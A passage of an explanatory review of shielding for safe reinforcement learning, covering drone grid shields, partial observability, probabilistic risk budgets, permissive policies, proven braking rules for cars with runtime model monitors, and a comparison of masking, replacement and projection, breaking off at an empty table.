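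According to Alshiekh and colleagues, this argument holds only if the shield stays the same during learning, since the agent faces a different MDP each time the shield changes. If the shield replaces unsafe actions instead of removing them from the agent's choices, it must also pick the replacements by a fixed rule or with fixed probabilities.

The agent must also be able to observe the state of the shield. Suppose the tank contains 50 litres and the valve is open. The agent can't close the valve yet if it opened one second ago, but can if it opened five seconds ago. An agent that sees only the water level can't tell these situations apart, so the same action seems to have different effects for no reason. For a simple objective such as "never enter these cells", the agent only needs to observe its position. A shield doesn't provide a convergence proof for the many neural network algorithms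 that lack one.

### Preventing a crash and ensuring a delivery

The formula G ¬collision is a *safety property*, which requires that something bad never happens. Any run that violates it does so at a particular moment, and a shield can block the action that would make the violation unavoidable. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. For the drone, one example is F delivered, where F means "at some point in the future". No finite flight violates this formula, because a drone that has hovered for a year could still deliver its package later.

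A shield can help with such a property by keeping the drone out of dead ends, for instance by forbidding a flight that would drain the battery far from any charger. But it can't make the drone deliver anything, because hovering next to the charger never leads to a dead end, so the shield always allows it. Forcing the drone to set off might be premature, since it might have left on its own a minute later.

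There is also no most permissive shield for liveness in general. Suppose a building stands between the drone and its destination. One policy takes the drone around the west side, another takes it around the east side, and both reach the destination. If the shield allows both directions in every cell south of the building, the drone can fly back and forth there forever. If the shield allows only one direction, it rules out a policy that would have worked. Safety properties don't have this problem, since any mixture of admissible actions keeps the drone in the safe region.

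One solution is to set a deadline, such as "Deliver within 30 minutes." This is a safety property, because a drone that is still carrying its package after 30 minutes has violated it. If the drone can always arrive in time under the model, whatever the wind does, then as time runs out the shield allows only the actions that still get it there by the deadline.

Another is to assume that the agent is *fair*, meaning that in any state it visits infinitely often, it also takes every admissible action infinitely often. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, prove that a shield that blocks dead ends is then enough. An agent that always gives each admissible action some fixed minimum probability is fair, so with this shield it reaches the goal with probability 1. However, the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes. In one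 of their tasks, the agent had to reach a door while escaping from a faster robot. With the shield, an agent choosing at random among the admissible actions reached the door in only 8 per cent of episodes, compared with about 1 per cent without the shield.

The shield in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) does more than block actions. It also shifts the agent's action probabilities towards actions that make progress to the goal, by an amount the user can set. With a weak setting, the agent's reward stays close to what it would have earned without this shift. A strong setting makes a robot go to its charging station as soon as its battery is low.

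### When the drone does not know where it is

So far, the shield has had access to the exact state. If the drone's position sensor is unreliable, the shield can instead track the set of all cells where the drone might be, called the *belief support*, and update it after each action and observation. An action is admissible only if it is safe from every cell in the set and leads to another set from which the drone can stay safe. In the grid above, if the drone might be in either 1A or 2A, the shield blocks flying east because that is unsafe from 2A. Two cells can also be safe individually but have no admissible action in common, so a drone that might be in either one is in danger.

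Updating the set doesn't require any probabilities. If the objective is only to avoid certain states, Carr and colleagues show that the model may include movements that never occur in reality, as long as it includes all those that do. If the agent also has to reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the movements that can occur. Otherwise, the shield could rely on a gust that never comes to carry the drone to its destination.

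Carr and colleagues tested such shields in six grid tasks over 5,000 episodes. An agent could break the objective at most once per episode. The table shows the number of violations during and after learning, averaged over the tasks, for one of the learning algorithms. In the last two rows, the agent first learnt with a shield, which the researchers then removed, either all at once or by applying it less and less often.

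| | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Removing the shield gradually left only five violations, so the agents had largely learnt to do without it. But the safety guarantee holds only while the shield is in place.

In one of the six tasks, the researchers gave an unshielded agent all the shield's information, including the list of admissible actions, but let it choose any action. A shielded agent that saw only the raw observations still did far better, so telling the unshielded agent which actions were safe wasn't enough.

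In a task where a rover had to cross a grid without running out of fuel, the shield hurt performance when episodes were very short. The unshielded rover often arrived in under 13 steps by risking an empty tank, while the shielded rover turned back to refuel and never arrived in time. This disadvantage faded with longer episodes.

### The cost of computing a shield

The backward calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model, but the model grows quickly with the number of things it includes. One drone in a grid of 100 cells has 100 possible positions. Two drones have 10,000 joint positions, and three have a million. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states but real applications may need far more.

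Unreliable sensors make this much worse. A system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible belief supports. The smallest of Carr and colleagues' tasks has 37 states, which gives about 137 billion possible belief supports. Most never occur, and practical algorithms avoid listing them all. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for this task and 167 seconds for the largest, which has 5,976 states. In the worst case, the time still grows exponentially with the number of states.

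Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the problem into parts. They might split a grid into four quarters and compute a shield for each. Each quarter's model also includes the cells just across its border, so that its shield accounts for where the agent might go when it leaves. They report that this works in environments a hundred times larger than other model-based methods can handle.

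Another way to save work is to compute the shield during the run. In their 2022 survey, Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that uses the time between two decisions to analyse only the states that the agent could reach in the next few steps. This avoids storing a huge table, but the analysis may not finish before the next decision. The method therefore suits systems that can safely stop and wait, which a drone in strong wind may be unable to do.

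### Generating the model and the shield automatically

The human effort has also been an obstacle. A designer had to write the model in a specialised language called PRISM, run a separate program to compute the shield, and connect its output to the learning software by hand. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, blame this work for the limited use of shields in practice and offer two tools to reduce it. *TempestPy* computes shields from within Python, the programming language used in most reinforcement learning research. *MiniGridSafe* is a collection of grid worlds with slippery floors and hostile robots. It lets a user generate a world's PRISM model with one command, then compute the shield and wrap it around the environment before training.

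In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling robot. The shield allowed no risk and treated the robot as an opponent, although the robot followed a fixed route. Over five runs, the shielded agents quickly learnt to reach the goal and kept avoiding the robot. The unshielded agents never learnt to avoid it, and the number of times it caught them rose steadily throughout training.

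If the agent is in a state with no admissible action, TempestPy allows the least risky actions, so the absolute guarantee covers only agents that start in the safe region. The program also lists every state individually, which limits it to small problems, though Pranger and Könighofer plan to change this.

MiniGridSafe can generate an exact model because each of its worlds is a program with known rules. For any other environment, the user has to write the model and a function that matches the agent's observations to the model's states.

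## When some risk is allowed: safe actions that add up to an unsafe policy

If no action is free of risk, the designer can replace the drone's absolute objective with a limit on the probability of disaster. Any mixture of admissible actions is safe under an absolute objective, but when the objective is a limit, individually acceptable risks can add up to more than the limit allows.

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that can take action A or action B. Its probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must be at most 10 per cent, and it meets this limit if it takes B at most once. Suppose that A is harmless and that B leads to a bad state 6 per cent of the time. A policy that takes B twice then has a risk of 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6 per cent, which is over the limit.

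Suppose the agent takes B at the first step and nothing bad happens. Könighofer and colleagues describe three rules a shield could follow when the agent selects B again.

The shield could count only the risk still to come, and allow B whenever the agent can still meet the limit from its present state by acting as safely as possible afterwards. Taking B now and A from then on carries a risk of 6 per cent, so the shield allows B. But it allows B at every later step for the same reason, and an agent that takes B all four times has a total risk of 1 − 0.94⁴, or about 22 per cent, which is more than twice the limit.

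The shield could also count past risks, and allow B only if the agent has not taken it before. Every policy then meets the limit. However, such rules are hard to compute. They also tend to be cautious, because the shield still counts a risk after the agent has come through it unharmed.

Or the shield could always block B, which works here because A is always available. But if A carried a risk of 1 per cent, a shield that allowed no risk would block both actions, even though an agent that always took A would have a total risk of only about 4 per cent.

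Könighofer and colleagues consider only future risk, which they regard as the natural extension of an absolute shield. One reason for this is that an agent that has survived one B faces the same future as an agent that never took it, so it seems odd to treat them differently. But if the limit is meant to cover the whole run, the shield doesn't enforce it, and the total risk can exceed the limit by more as the run gets longer. Over 40 steps, an agent that always took B would have about a 92 per cent chance of disaster.

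### Computing a shield that looks ahead

For this rule, the designer needs to know the lowest probability of disaster the agent can still achieve after each action. The designer can find it with the drone's backward calculation, using probabilities instead of marking cells as dangerous.

Suppose the drone has a one in ten chance of meeting a gust on each move. In 4B, its best action is to fly north, which ends in the building only if there is a gust, so the risk is 10 per cent. Flying north from 3A leads to 3B, where the drone can still avoid any crash, unless a gust carries it to 4B, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Flying east from 2A leads to 3A nine times in ten and otherwise to 3B, so the risk is 0.9 per cent. A shield with a limit of 5 per cent therefore allows the drone to fly east from 2A, which the absolute shield forbade. It still forbids flying east from 3B, which has a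 risk of 9 per cent.

The calculation often covers only a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. An event with a small fixed probability at every step is certain to happen eventually, so a limit with no horizon could be almost as strict as a ban on all risk.

Könighofer and colleagues tested such shields in a simulated grid where a drone had to deliver a package without hitting a building. Each cell had its own wind direction, and the wind had a 5 per cent chance of displacing the drone. The shields looked 20 steps ahead, with risk limits of 0, 3 and 5 per cent. Lower limits led to fewer crashes during training. But the agents that could take some risk learnt faster and earned more reward than the agent with no shield or the one whose shield allowed no risk.

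The routes the agents learnt help explain this. The unshielded agent took the shortest and narrowest route, which had a relatively high risk of a crash. With a limit of 3 or 5 per cent, the agent could still fly between the buildings but had to keep slightly further away from them. With a limit of 0, it had to go all the way round them, which lowered its final reward. These results come from a single grid. The limits also apply to each decision, so they don't guarantee that at most 3 or 5 per cent of flights end in a crash.

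Researchers still use shields of this kind. The shields in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both leave out past risk to keep the calculation manageable. The second is for agents that learn from recorded data.

### Permissive policies

A *permissive policy* gives a set of allowed actions for each state, chosen so that every policy that keeps to these sets meets the limit. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues developed a way to compute one in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015). They wanted a controller to have alternatives if one of its actions became unavailable, and were not concerned with learning. For example, an app that can get share prices from several sources could switch to another if one failed.

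In their method, a variable for each action in each state is 1 if the permissive policy allows the action and 0 if it doesn't. Other variables track the worst result that any permitted choice of actions could produce from each state. When the objective is a limit on risk, the worst-case risk from the starting state must not exceed that limit. The designer also assigns a penalty for blocking each action, and a solver looks for the permissive policy with the lowest total penalty.

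Dräger and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. In practice, the faster of two solvers took about 4 seconds on a model with 96,666 states but 209 seconds on one with 21,593 states. Finding a single good policy for the smaller model took only about 2 seconds. The solvers improve their solutions as they run, so a designer can stop early and use a permissive policy that is safe but blocks more than necessary.

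*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) uses permissive policies to make learning safe and shows why there may be no single largest one. In its example, an agent chooses between a and b in one state and between c and d in another, and its risk must be at most 30 per cent. Choosing a and c gives a risk of 36 per cent, but the other three combinations are safe. A permissive policy that allowed all three would also allow a with c, so the designer has to block a or c. Each option keeps a safe policy that the other removes: blocking a keeps b with c, and blocking c keeps a with d.

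The same thing happens in the four-step example. If the allowed actions depend only on the step, the designer can allow B at any one of the four steps, but not at more than one. This gives four permissive policies, none of which contains another. To let the agent take B once at a time of its choosing, the state must also record whether the agent has already taken B.

A list of every combination of actions that breaks the limit would describe all the safe policies, but Junges and colleagues prove that this list can grow exponentially with the number of states. In the examples they use for the proof, a chain of 20 choices has at least 184,756 such combinations.

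The method therefore uses one permissive policy at a time. It assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities but not the costs, such as how much fuel a robot uses on each surface. A solver finds a safe permissive policy, and the agent learns the lowest-cost policy within it. The solver then looks for a permissive policy that offers something new. This repeats until the cost is low enough or matches a lower bound calculated without the safety requirement, since no safe policy can then have a lower cost.

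Junges and colleagues prove that every permissive policy the solver finds is safe, and that the solver can find every safe permissive policy that uses fixed lists of actions. The procedure therefore eventually finds the best policy of this kind, though in the worst case it has to go through all the safe ones.

In one test, a robot had to cross a 5 by 5 grid with at most a 10 per cent risk of bumping into a janitor who wandered at random. The first permissive policy took 813 seconds to compute, but it already contained the best safe policy. In another test, an explorer had to cross a grid without going too far between successful radio contacts. The best policy found after one round used 113.3 units of energy, and the best after three rounds used 57.3, compared with an optimum of 54.5. On a larger grid, with 1,495 states, the best policy found after seven rounds and 22 minutes of computing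 still used about 7 per cent more energy than the optimum.

Junges and colleagues also noticed that permissive policies with many allowed actions often let the agent reach only a few states. The solver can allow every action in a state the agent can never reach, which raises the number of allowed actions without giving the agent more freedom.

### When remembering the past is not enough

Remembering past actions solves the four-step example because the risks come one after another. Heck and colleagues give an example where the risks lie on separate branches. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent left or right. On each side it can take a harmless action or one that is certain to end in disaster, and the chance of disaster must not exceed 50 per cent. A policy that takes the disastrous action on only one side meets this limit, whichever side it is.

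When the agent is on the left, its history doesn't show what it would have done on the right. If the shield allows the reckless action on both sides, an agent that takes it on both sides always ends in disaster. If the shield blocks the action on one side, it interferes with a policy that takes the action only on that side, which was within the limit. A shield that relies only on the agent's history and present choice can't avoid both problems.

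Such a shield needs an assumption about the branches it doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues describe a *pessimistic* shield, based on the worst case, and an *optimistic* one, based on the best case. In their tests, the pessimistic shield allowed the same actions as one that permits no risk. The optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and it can't guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit. They also build shields gradually from records of what agents did, adding permissions only while the total risk stays within the limit. These shields are safe and allow much more than the pessimistic one, but they may need many records.

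### Giving the agent a risk budget

The agent can avoid the problem by committing in advance to how it will divide the risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives each state a budget, defined as the highest probability of disaster allowed from that state onward. Whenever the agent acts, it also assigns a budget to every state that might come next. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, must not exceed the current budget. No state's budget may be lower than the lowest risk achievable from it, so a disaster state always has a budget of 1.

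In the four-step example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.10. If it takes B, it must assign 1 to disaster and some budget b to survival, with

0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × b ≤ 0.10.

The largest possible b is about 0.043, so after surviving, the agent can't take B again with certainty, which would need a budget of 0.06. But it can take B with a probability of about 71 per cent and A otherwise, which brings its total risk to 10 per cent.

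In the coin-toss example, the agent has to divide its budget before the toss. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the other way round, but not 1 to both. It can therefore follow either of the two policies, but not the one that is reckless on both sides. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' result, because the shield now uses the agent's commitment as well as the agent's history.

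The guarantee holds because the average budget never rises. It starts at 0.10 and disaster counts as 1, so the probability of disaster is at most 10 per cent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, if the lowest achievable risks are known exactly, the best policy in this enlarged problem achieves as much reward as the best safe policy in the original one. Adding the budget to the state makes lists of admissible choices work again, as adding the robot's motion did on the icy floor.

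The designer could instead fix the risk allowed at each step in advance. *RECREG* (2026) proves that a shielded policy meets the limit if the sum of these amounts does not exceed it. This is simpler but less flexible. If the designer divided a 10 per cent limit equally among four steps, each would get 2.5 per cent and the agent could never take B. *ProSh* (2025) also attaches a budget to each state, but for a limit on expected cost and without a known model.

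Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their budget shield on tasks including a version of *Pacman* with more than 100,000 states. The agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every task, and it earned far more reward than two methods that build the constraint into learning. It usually learnt slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly when the direct route led through lava.

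The limit applies to each run, though, and training takes many runs. In *Pacman*, the limit allowed the ghost to catch the agent in at most 1 per cent of games. Training lasted 500,000 steps, or at least 500 games, since each game had at most 1,000 steps. An agent that reached this limit would be caught about five times or more on average during training.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

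If the true risk of B is 7 per cent instead of 6, an agent that used its whole budget as above would exceed the limit. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces each exact set of transition probabilities with a range of possible ones. This gives a *robust MDP*, in which an imagined opponent picks the probabilities from these ranges. The shield allows a choice only if the average of the next budgets stays within the present budget whatever the opponent picks.

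Suppose the designer knows only that the risk of B is between 5 and 7 per cent. The opponent picks 7, so an agent that takes B and survives has a budget of 0.03/0.93, or about 0.032, instead of 0.043. It can then take B again with a probability of only about 46 per cent. If the true risk is 6 per cent, its total risk is about 8.6 per cent, so the uncertainty restricts the agent more than the limit requires.

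The paper proves that the agent always has an admissible choice left, and that every policy it can follow stays within the limit for all probabilities in the ranges. It also proves that for any policy that is safe throughout the ranges, the shield allows one that earns almost as much reward, and that the difference disappears if the calculated lowest risks are exact. This guarantee about reward needs an extra condition if the shield uses only a simplified version of the state.

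When the ranges are estimated from data, they contain the true probabilities only with a chosen level of confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, for example, there is up to a 5 per cent chance that the ranges are wrong, in which case the proof that the policy stays within a 1 per cent risk limit no longer holds.

In the paper's experiments, the robust shields stayed within their risk limits in all three test environments. Shields that treated estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards, but they often exceeded their limits when there was little data. The robust shields earned less at first and caught up as the data increased. With too little data, the probability ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each safety figure came from only 15 test episodes, repeated for three training runs. That is too few to detect a small excess over the limit, so the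 evidence that the robust shields are safe is mainly the proof.

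## A car with a proven braking rule, and what happens when the model is wrong

The drone's shield came from an algorithm that worked through every cell of a grid. A car, like the pendulum, has no such list of states. A designer can instead describe the car's motion with differential equations, write a rule for when it may accelerate, and prove that the rule keeps it safe using a *theorem prover*, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) let a learning agent choose only among actions proven safe. They added a monitor that checks, while the car drives, whether it still moves as the equations predict. If it doesn't, the agent may take any action. They call the method *justified speculative control*.

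### Deriving and proving the rule

In the simplest case, a car drives along a straight road towards a fixed obstacle. At least once every ε seconds, it chooses to brake at rate b or accelerate at rate A. (Here ε is a time, not the probability of a random action.) The safety objective is to never hit the obstacle.

At speed v, the car needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. Before accelerating, it must allow for the worst case, in which it accelerates for the full ε seconds and only then brakes. It covers εv + Aε²/2 while accelerating and reaches a speed of v + Aε, so it needs a further (v + Aε)²/2b to stop. Adding the two distances and multiplying out the square gives the rule. The car may accelerate only if its distance from the obstacle is at least

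v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

The first term is the distance the car would need if it braked at once, and the second is the extra distance it needs because it accelerates first.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, with b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s. If it accelerates, it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s, then needs 44.1 metres to stop. The total is 54.35 metres. With 55 metres of free road the car may accelerate or brake, but with 54 it must brake.

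To prove the rule, a designer can write the system in *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language that combines a controller's separate decisions with continuous motion. The theorem has the form

init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe.

It means if the car starts in a state that satisfies the condition init, it stays safe however many times it makes a decision (ctrl) and then moves according to the equations (plant). The proof needs an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, guarantees safety and still holds after every round. For the car, the invariant is that the distance to the obstacle is at least v²/(2b). Braking preserves this invariant, and so does accelerating when the rule allows.

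The invariant describes the safe region with a formula instead of a table of cells, so one proof covers every speed and distance, and every positive value of A, b and ε. However, no algorithm can decide all statements of this kind. Fulton and Platzer explain in *Safe AI for CPS* that developers have to combine their own work with the partial automation of a theorem prover such as KeYmaera X, which the paper uses.

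### What the agent may do after a mismatch

KeYmaera X can turn a proven theorem into two checks that run while the car drives, using a method that Mitsch and Platzer introduced in *ModelPlex*. The *controller monitor* checks whether the proof covers a proposed action, so it supplies the list of admissible actions. The *model monitor* checks whether the last step fits the equations. For example, if the car has braked for half a second from 20 m/s, it should now be travelling at 17.5 m/s and have covered 9.375 metres.

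Neither monitor depends on how the controller makes its decisions, so *ModelPlex* can also monitor neural networks. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) explains this using the example of a network that drives on a highway.

As long as the model monitor finds no mismatch, the agent may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. Fulton and Platzer prove that, if the equations are accurate for these actions, the agent never enters an unsafe state, whatever learning algorithm it uses. After a mismatch, the agent may choose any action for its next decision.

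When the model is wrong, the proof no longer applies. Mitsch and Platzer write that every model deviates from the real world, and that if the system doesn't fit the model, "all bets are off". An action on the list of safe actions may now be dangerous, and the best available action may be missing from it. For example, if the obstacle starts rolling towards the car, stopping won't prevent a collision, but reversing might. Fulton and Platzer therefore think the restriction is no longer justified. In a refined version, the agent receives a reward for reducing the gap between what the model predicts and what the sensors measure, which should lead it back to states where the proof applies.

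This argument shows that the list has lost its guarantee, but not that the agent will do better without it. If the brakes are a little weak, braking is still much better than accelerating towards a wall. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a more conventional use of the monitors. They sit between the controller and the actuators, and a safe fallback action replaces any decision they reject.

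### When the brakes are weaker than the model assumes

Suppose the car can brake at only 4 m/s², but its rule still assumes 5. With exactly 54.35 metres of free road, the rule allows it to accelerate. It covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s, as before, but now needs 55.1 metres to stop instead of 44.1. The total is about 65.4 metres, about 11 metres more than it has. It hits the obstacle at about 9.4 m/s, or 34 km/h, although it obeyed the rule throughout.

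The model monitor detects the fault too late, because the car moves exactly as the equations predict while it accelerates. After the first half-second of braking, its speed is 19 m/s instead of the predicted 18.5, and the monitor reports a mismatch. By then the car needs 45.1 metres to stop and has only 34.1 left. Neither freeing the agent nor switching to a fallback that brakes helps, since the car is already braking as hard as it can. If it had braked instead of accelerating, it would have needed 50 metres and stopped in time.

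An earlier test of the brakes would have helped. If the car had braked for half a second when it was still 100 metres away, it would have slowed to 18 m/s instead of the predicted 17.5, with 90.5 metres left and only 40.5 needed to stop. However, the 2018 algorithm would soon discard this evidence, because its model monitor checks only the last step. Once the car accelerated as predicted, the old rule would apply again, still with b = 5.

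Monitoring therefore helps only if the fault appears while the car still has room to respond and the controller then acts usefully on the warning. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that run-time protection in general needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, and that designers should report the longest delay before the switch.

The designer can also build in the extra distance in advance. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer add to the car's acceleration an unknown disturbance d with a known maximum. The rule then assumes that the car accelerates harder and brakes less well than intended. If d can be as much as 1 m/s², the required distance rises from 54.35 to about 68.2 metres, which is enough for the car with weak brakes. As with the gusts in the drone's safety game, the rule covers unlikely disturbances as well as common ones. Fulton and Platzer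 acknowledge that the guarantee holds under a mismatch only if the deviation from the model has a known limit.

### The cruise-control experiments

Fulton and Platzer tested their 2018 method in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another without hitting it or losing track of it. The agent observed the distance between the cars and their relative speed, which it could increase, reduce or leave unchanged. The controller monitor always allowed actions that moved the cars apart, so an agent could meet the safety objective by dropping further and further back.

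Both the restricted agent and an ordinary one used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. After training, Fulton and Platzer ran each policy from every starting state in which a crash was avoidable. In a second experiment, a random jolt that the model did not allow for brought the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5 per cent. The table shows how many starting states led to each result after 100,000 training steps.

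| Simulation | Agent | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | Restricted | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | Ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With jolts | Restricted | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With jolts | Ordinary | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The restricted agent never crashed when the model was accurate. It followed steadily from more starting states than the ordinary agent did, but still from less than 4 per cent of the total. It fell behind from almost all the others. Fulton and Platzer's own figures show that it fell behind more than five times as often as the ordinary agent, although they write that it did so less often.

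The ordinary agent was a weak comparison because it had barely learnt the task. After 100,000 steps it still crashed from 82 per cent of the starting states, hardly fewer than after 1,000. The experiment supports the safety theorem, but gives little evidence of how the restriction would affect an agent that drives competently.

The theorem no longer applied once there were jolts, yet the restricted agent crashed from only five starting states. In a third experiment, Fulton and Platzer added the reward for returning to modelled states. This reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 3 to 2 when jolts had a probability of 5 per cent, from 18 to 16 at 25 per cent, and from 41 to 34 at 50 per cent. The differences are small, and Fulton and Platzer describe their results as preliminary.

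Brief jolts are also an easy kind of mismatch for this method. After each one, the cars move as the model predicts again, so the rule is correct for the next decision, whereas weak brakes make it wrong every time.

### Keeping several models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) deals with lasting errors by starting with several candidate models. The agent may take an action only if it is safe under every candidate not yet ruled out. When a step contradicts a candidate, the algorithm removes that candidate for good.

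Suppose the candidates for the car are b = 5 and b = 4. At 20 m/s, the car must now have about 65.4 metres of free road before it may accelerate. If its brakes are good, the first half-second of braking rules out b = 4, and the required distance falls to 54.35 metres. If they are weak, the same test rules out b = 5, and the required distance stays the same. The car is safe in both cases, and discovering good brakes late only means it drives too cautiously for longer.

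In an active version of the algorithm, the agent also looks for evidence by sometimes preferring a safe action for which the candidate models predict different results, such as braking briefly on an empty road. If the agent can expose every wrong candidate this way from every state, it is eventually left with only the accurate model, with probability 1. Otherwise, some wrong candidates may remain forever, which reduces performance but not safety.

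Fulton and Platzer tested the method on cruise control, with the car's relative acceleration multiplied by an unknown factor that was fixed at a random value for each episode. Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps, the new method had no crashes, while the 2018 method had 204. The new method also earned more reward. In another simulation, a car crossed an intersection and then met a pedestrian who might step onto a crossing. The algorithm restored all the candidates at the start of each part of the journey, because evidence about the first situation might not apply to the second.

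The safety theorem requires one of the initial candidates to be accurate. To make this more likely, Fulton and Platzer developed ways to edit a model and its proof together, for example by adding a disturbance or letting a fixed obstacle move. But if the candidates assume braking at 5 and 4 m/s² and the car can brake at only 3, the rule lets it accelerate with 65.4 metres left, although it needs 83.75 to accelerate and then stop. When the car first brakes, its deceleration matches neither candidate, so both are ruled out. With no candidates remaining, the algorithm allows every action, as the 2018 algorithm does after a mismatch.

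### Starting cautiously and learning the limits

A designer can also start with a cautious limit and relax it as measurements come in, instead of listing candidates. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track. The train has the same basic rule as the car, but its actual acceleration depends on the commanded acceleration in a way that the designer doesn't know exactly. The shield therefore assumes the weakest braking that is still consistent with the evidence.

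The designer might initially assume that the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², which gives a limit of 83.75 metres at 20 m/s. If measurements later show that they achieve at least 3.9 m/s², the limit falls to about 66.8 metres. New evidence can only make the shield more permissive, so any state it already treated as safe remains safe.

Measurements are noisy, so each new limit has a small chance of being wrong. Averaging several measurements allows a tighter limit for the same chance of error. The designer sets a total probability of failure, typically about one in a million, and each update uses up part of it. If too little remains for an update, the shield keeps its old limits.

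The agent can learn when to make these updates and how much weight to give each measurement, but it must decide without looking at the measured values. Otherwise, it could measure the brakes ten times and keep only the result that makes them look best. For a similar reason, it may not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

In this example, the unknown quantities stay constant. If the brakes wear out after the measurements, the limit based on 3.9 m/s² becomes unsafe, and the shield cannot tighten it again. Feng and colleagues also show how to handle a quantity that varies, such as the slope of the track. The designer must know how quickly the slope can change with distance, and a measurement then counts for less as the train moves away from where it was taken.

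Other recent methods change the model after problems appear. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the shield's assumptions about the environment in temporal logic, detects violations during a run and repairs the assumptions. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent first updates its model after 1,000 episodes, and the new shield is usually very different from the old one. Before that update, safety depends heavily on the initial estimates, and under optimistic estimates almost every action counts as safe. Heck and colleagues point out that shields with adaptive models can offer provable safety only with a formal guarantee that the model is accurate.

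### When the car reads its position from images

The braking rule also assumes that the car knows its distance from the obstacle. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) study agents that see only images. Before an agent starts learning, the researchers train a separate neural network to locate the objects that matter for safety. The controller monitor uses these positions to check each action, and a randomly chosen safe action replaces any that fails. The agent still learns from the whole image, so nobody has to label the objects that only affect its reward.

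The safety theorem assumes that the network places every object within a known distance of its true position. If the car and the obstacle may each be half a metre from where the network puts them, the gap between them may be a metre shorter than it appears, so the car's limit rises from 54.35 to 55.35 metres.

Hunt and colleagues compared restricted and ordinary agents in four simple simulated tasks, with at least four runs of each. The ordinary agents took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, depending on the task, and the restricted agents took none. In cruise control, the restricted agent earned a reward of 967, compared with 529 for the ordinary one. In the other three tasks, the two earned similar rewards.

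One of these tasks gave the agent an incentive to behave unsafely. It earned points for clearing up mess, and whenever it hit an obstacle, the obstacle disappeared and more mess appeared. The restricted agent couldn't exploit this.

Unlike the 2018 method, this one has no model monitor, so nothing detects the error if the network misses an obstacle or the brakes are weaker than the equations assume. The tasks were also visually simple enough for the network to learn from one picture of each object, pasted onto a background in different positions, but roads are far more varied.

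*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces the single estimated position with a set of possible states, much like the shield for a drone with an unreliable position sensor. The number of possible sets grows exponentially here too, so computing the shield during the run can require less computation.

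## Blocking, replacing or correcting an action: a comparison on control benchmarks

A designer who knows which actions are safe still has to decide what happens when the agent prefers an unsafe one. Alshiekh and colleagues' grid-world agents were equally safe, but the paths they learnt depended on how the shield treated rejected choices. Krasowski and colleagues compared three options on two standard control problems. With *masking*, the agent can choose only safe actions. With *replacement*, the agent can propose any action, but the system substitutes a safe one for any unsafe proposal. With *projection*, the system changes an unsafe proposal to the nearest safe action.

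### The three methods on one small example

Suppose an agent can apply a torque of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and only −2, −1 and 0 are safe in its current state. Its policy gives the five torques probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so the agent would choose an unsafe torque 60 per cent of the time.

Masking sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest. If π(a|s) is the original probability of action a in state s, a safe action's new probability is

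π(a|s) / Σ π(b|s),

where the sum covers every safe action b. In the example the sum is 0.4, so each safe torque becomes two and a half times as likely as before.

Replacement draws an action a from the original policy and executes

a if a is safe, and ψ(s) otherwise.

The replacement function ψ either picks a safe action at random or uses a fallback controller that the designer knows to be safe. Projection executes the safe action b that minimises dist(a, b), its distance from the proposed action a. The table shows how often the agent applies each torque.

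| Torque | Original policy | Masking | Random replacement | Fallback to −2 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
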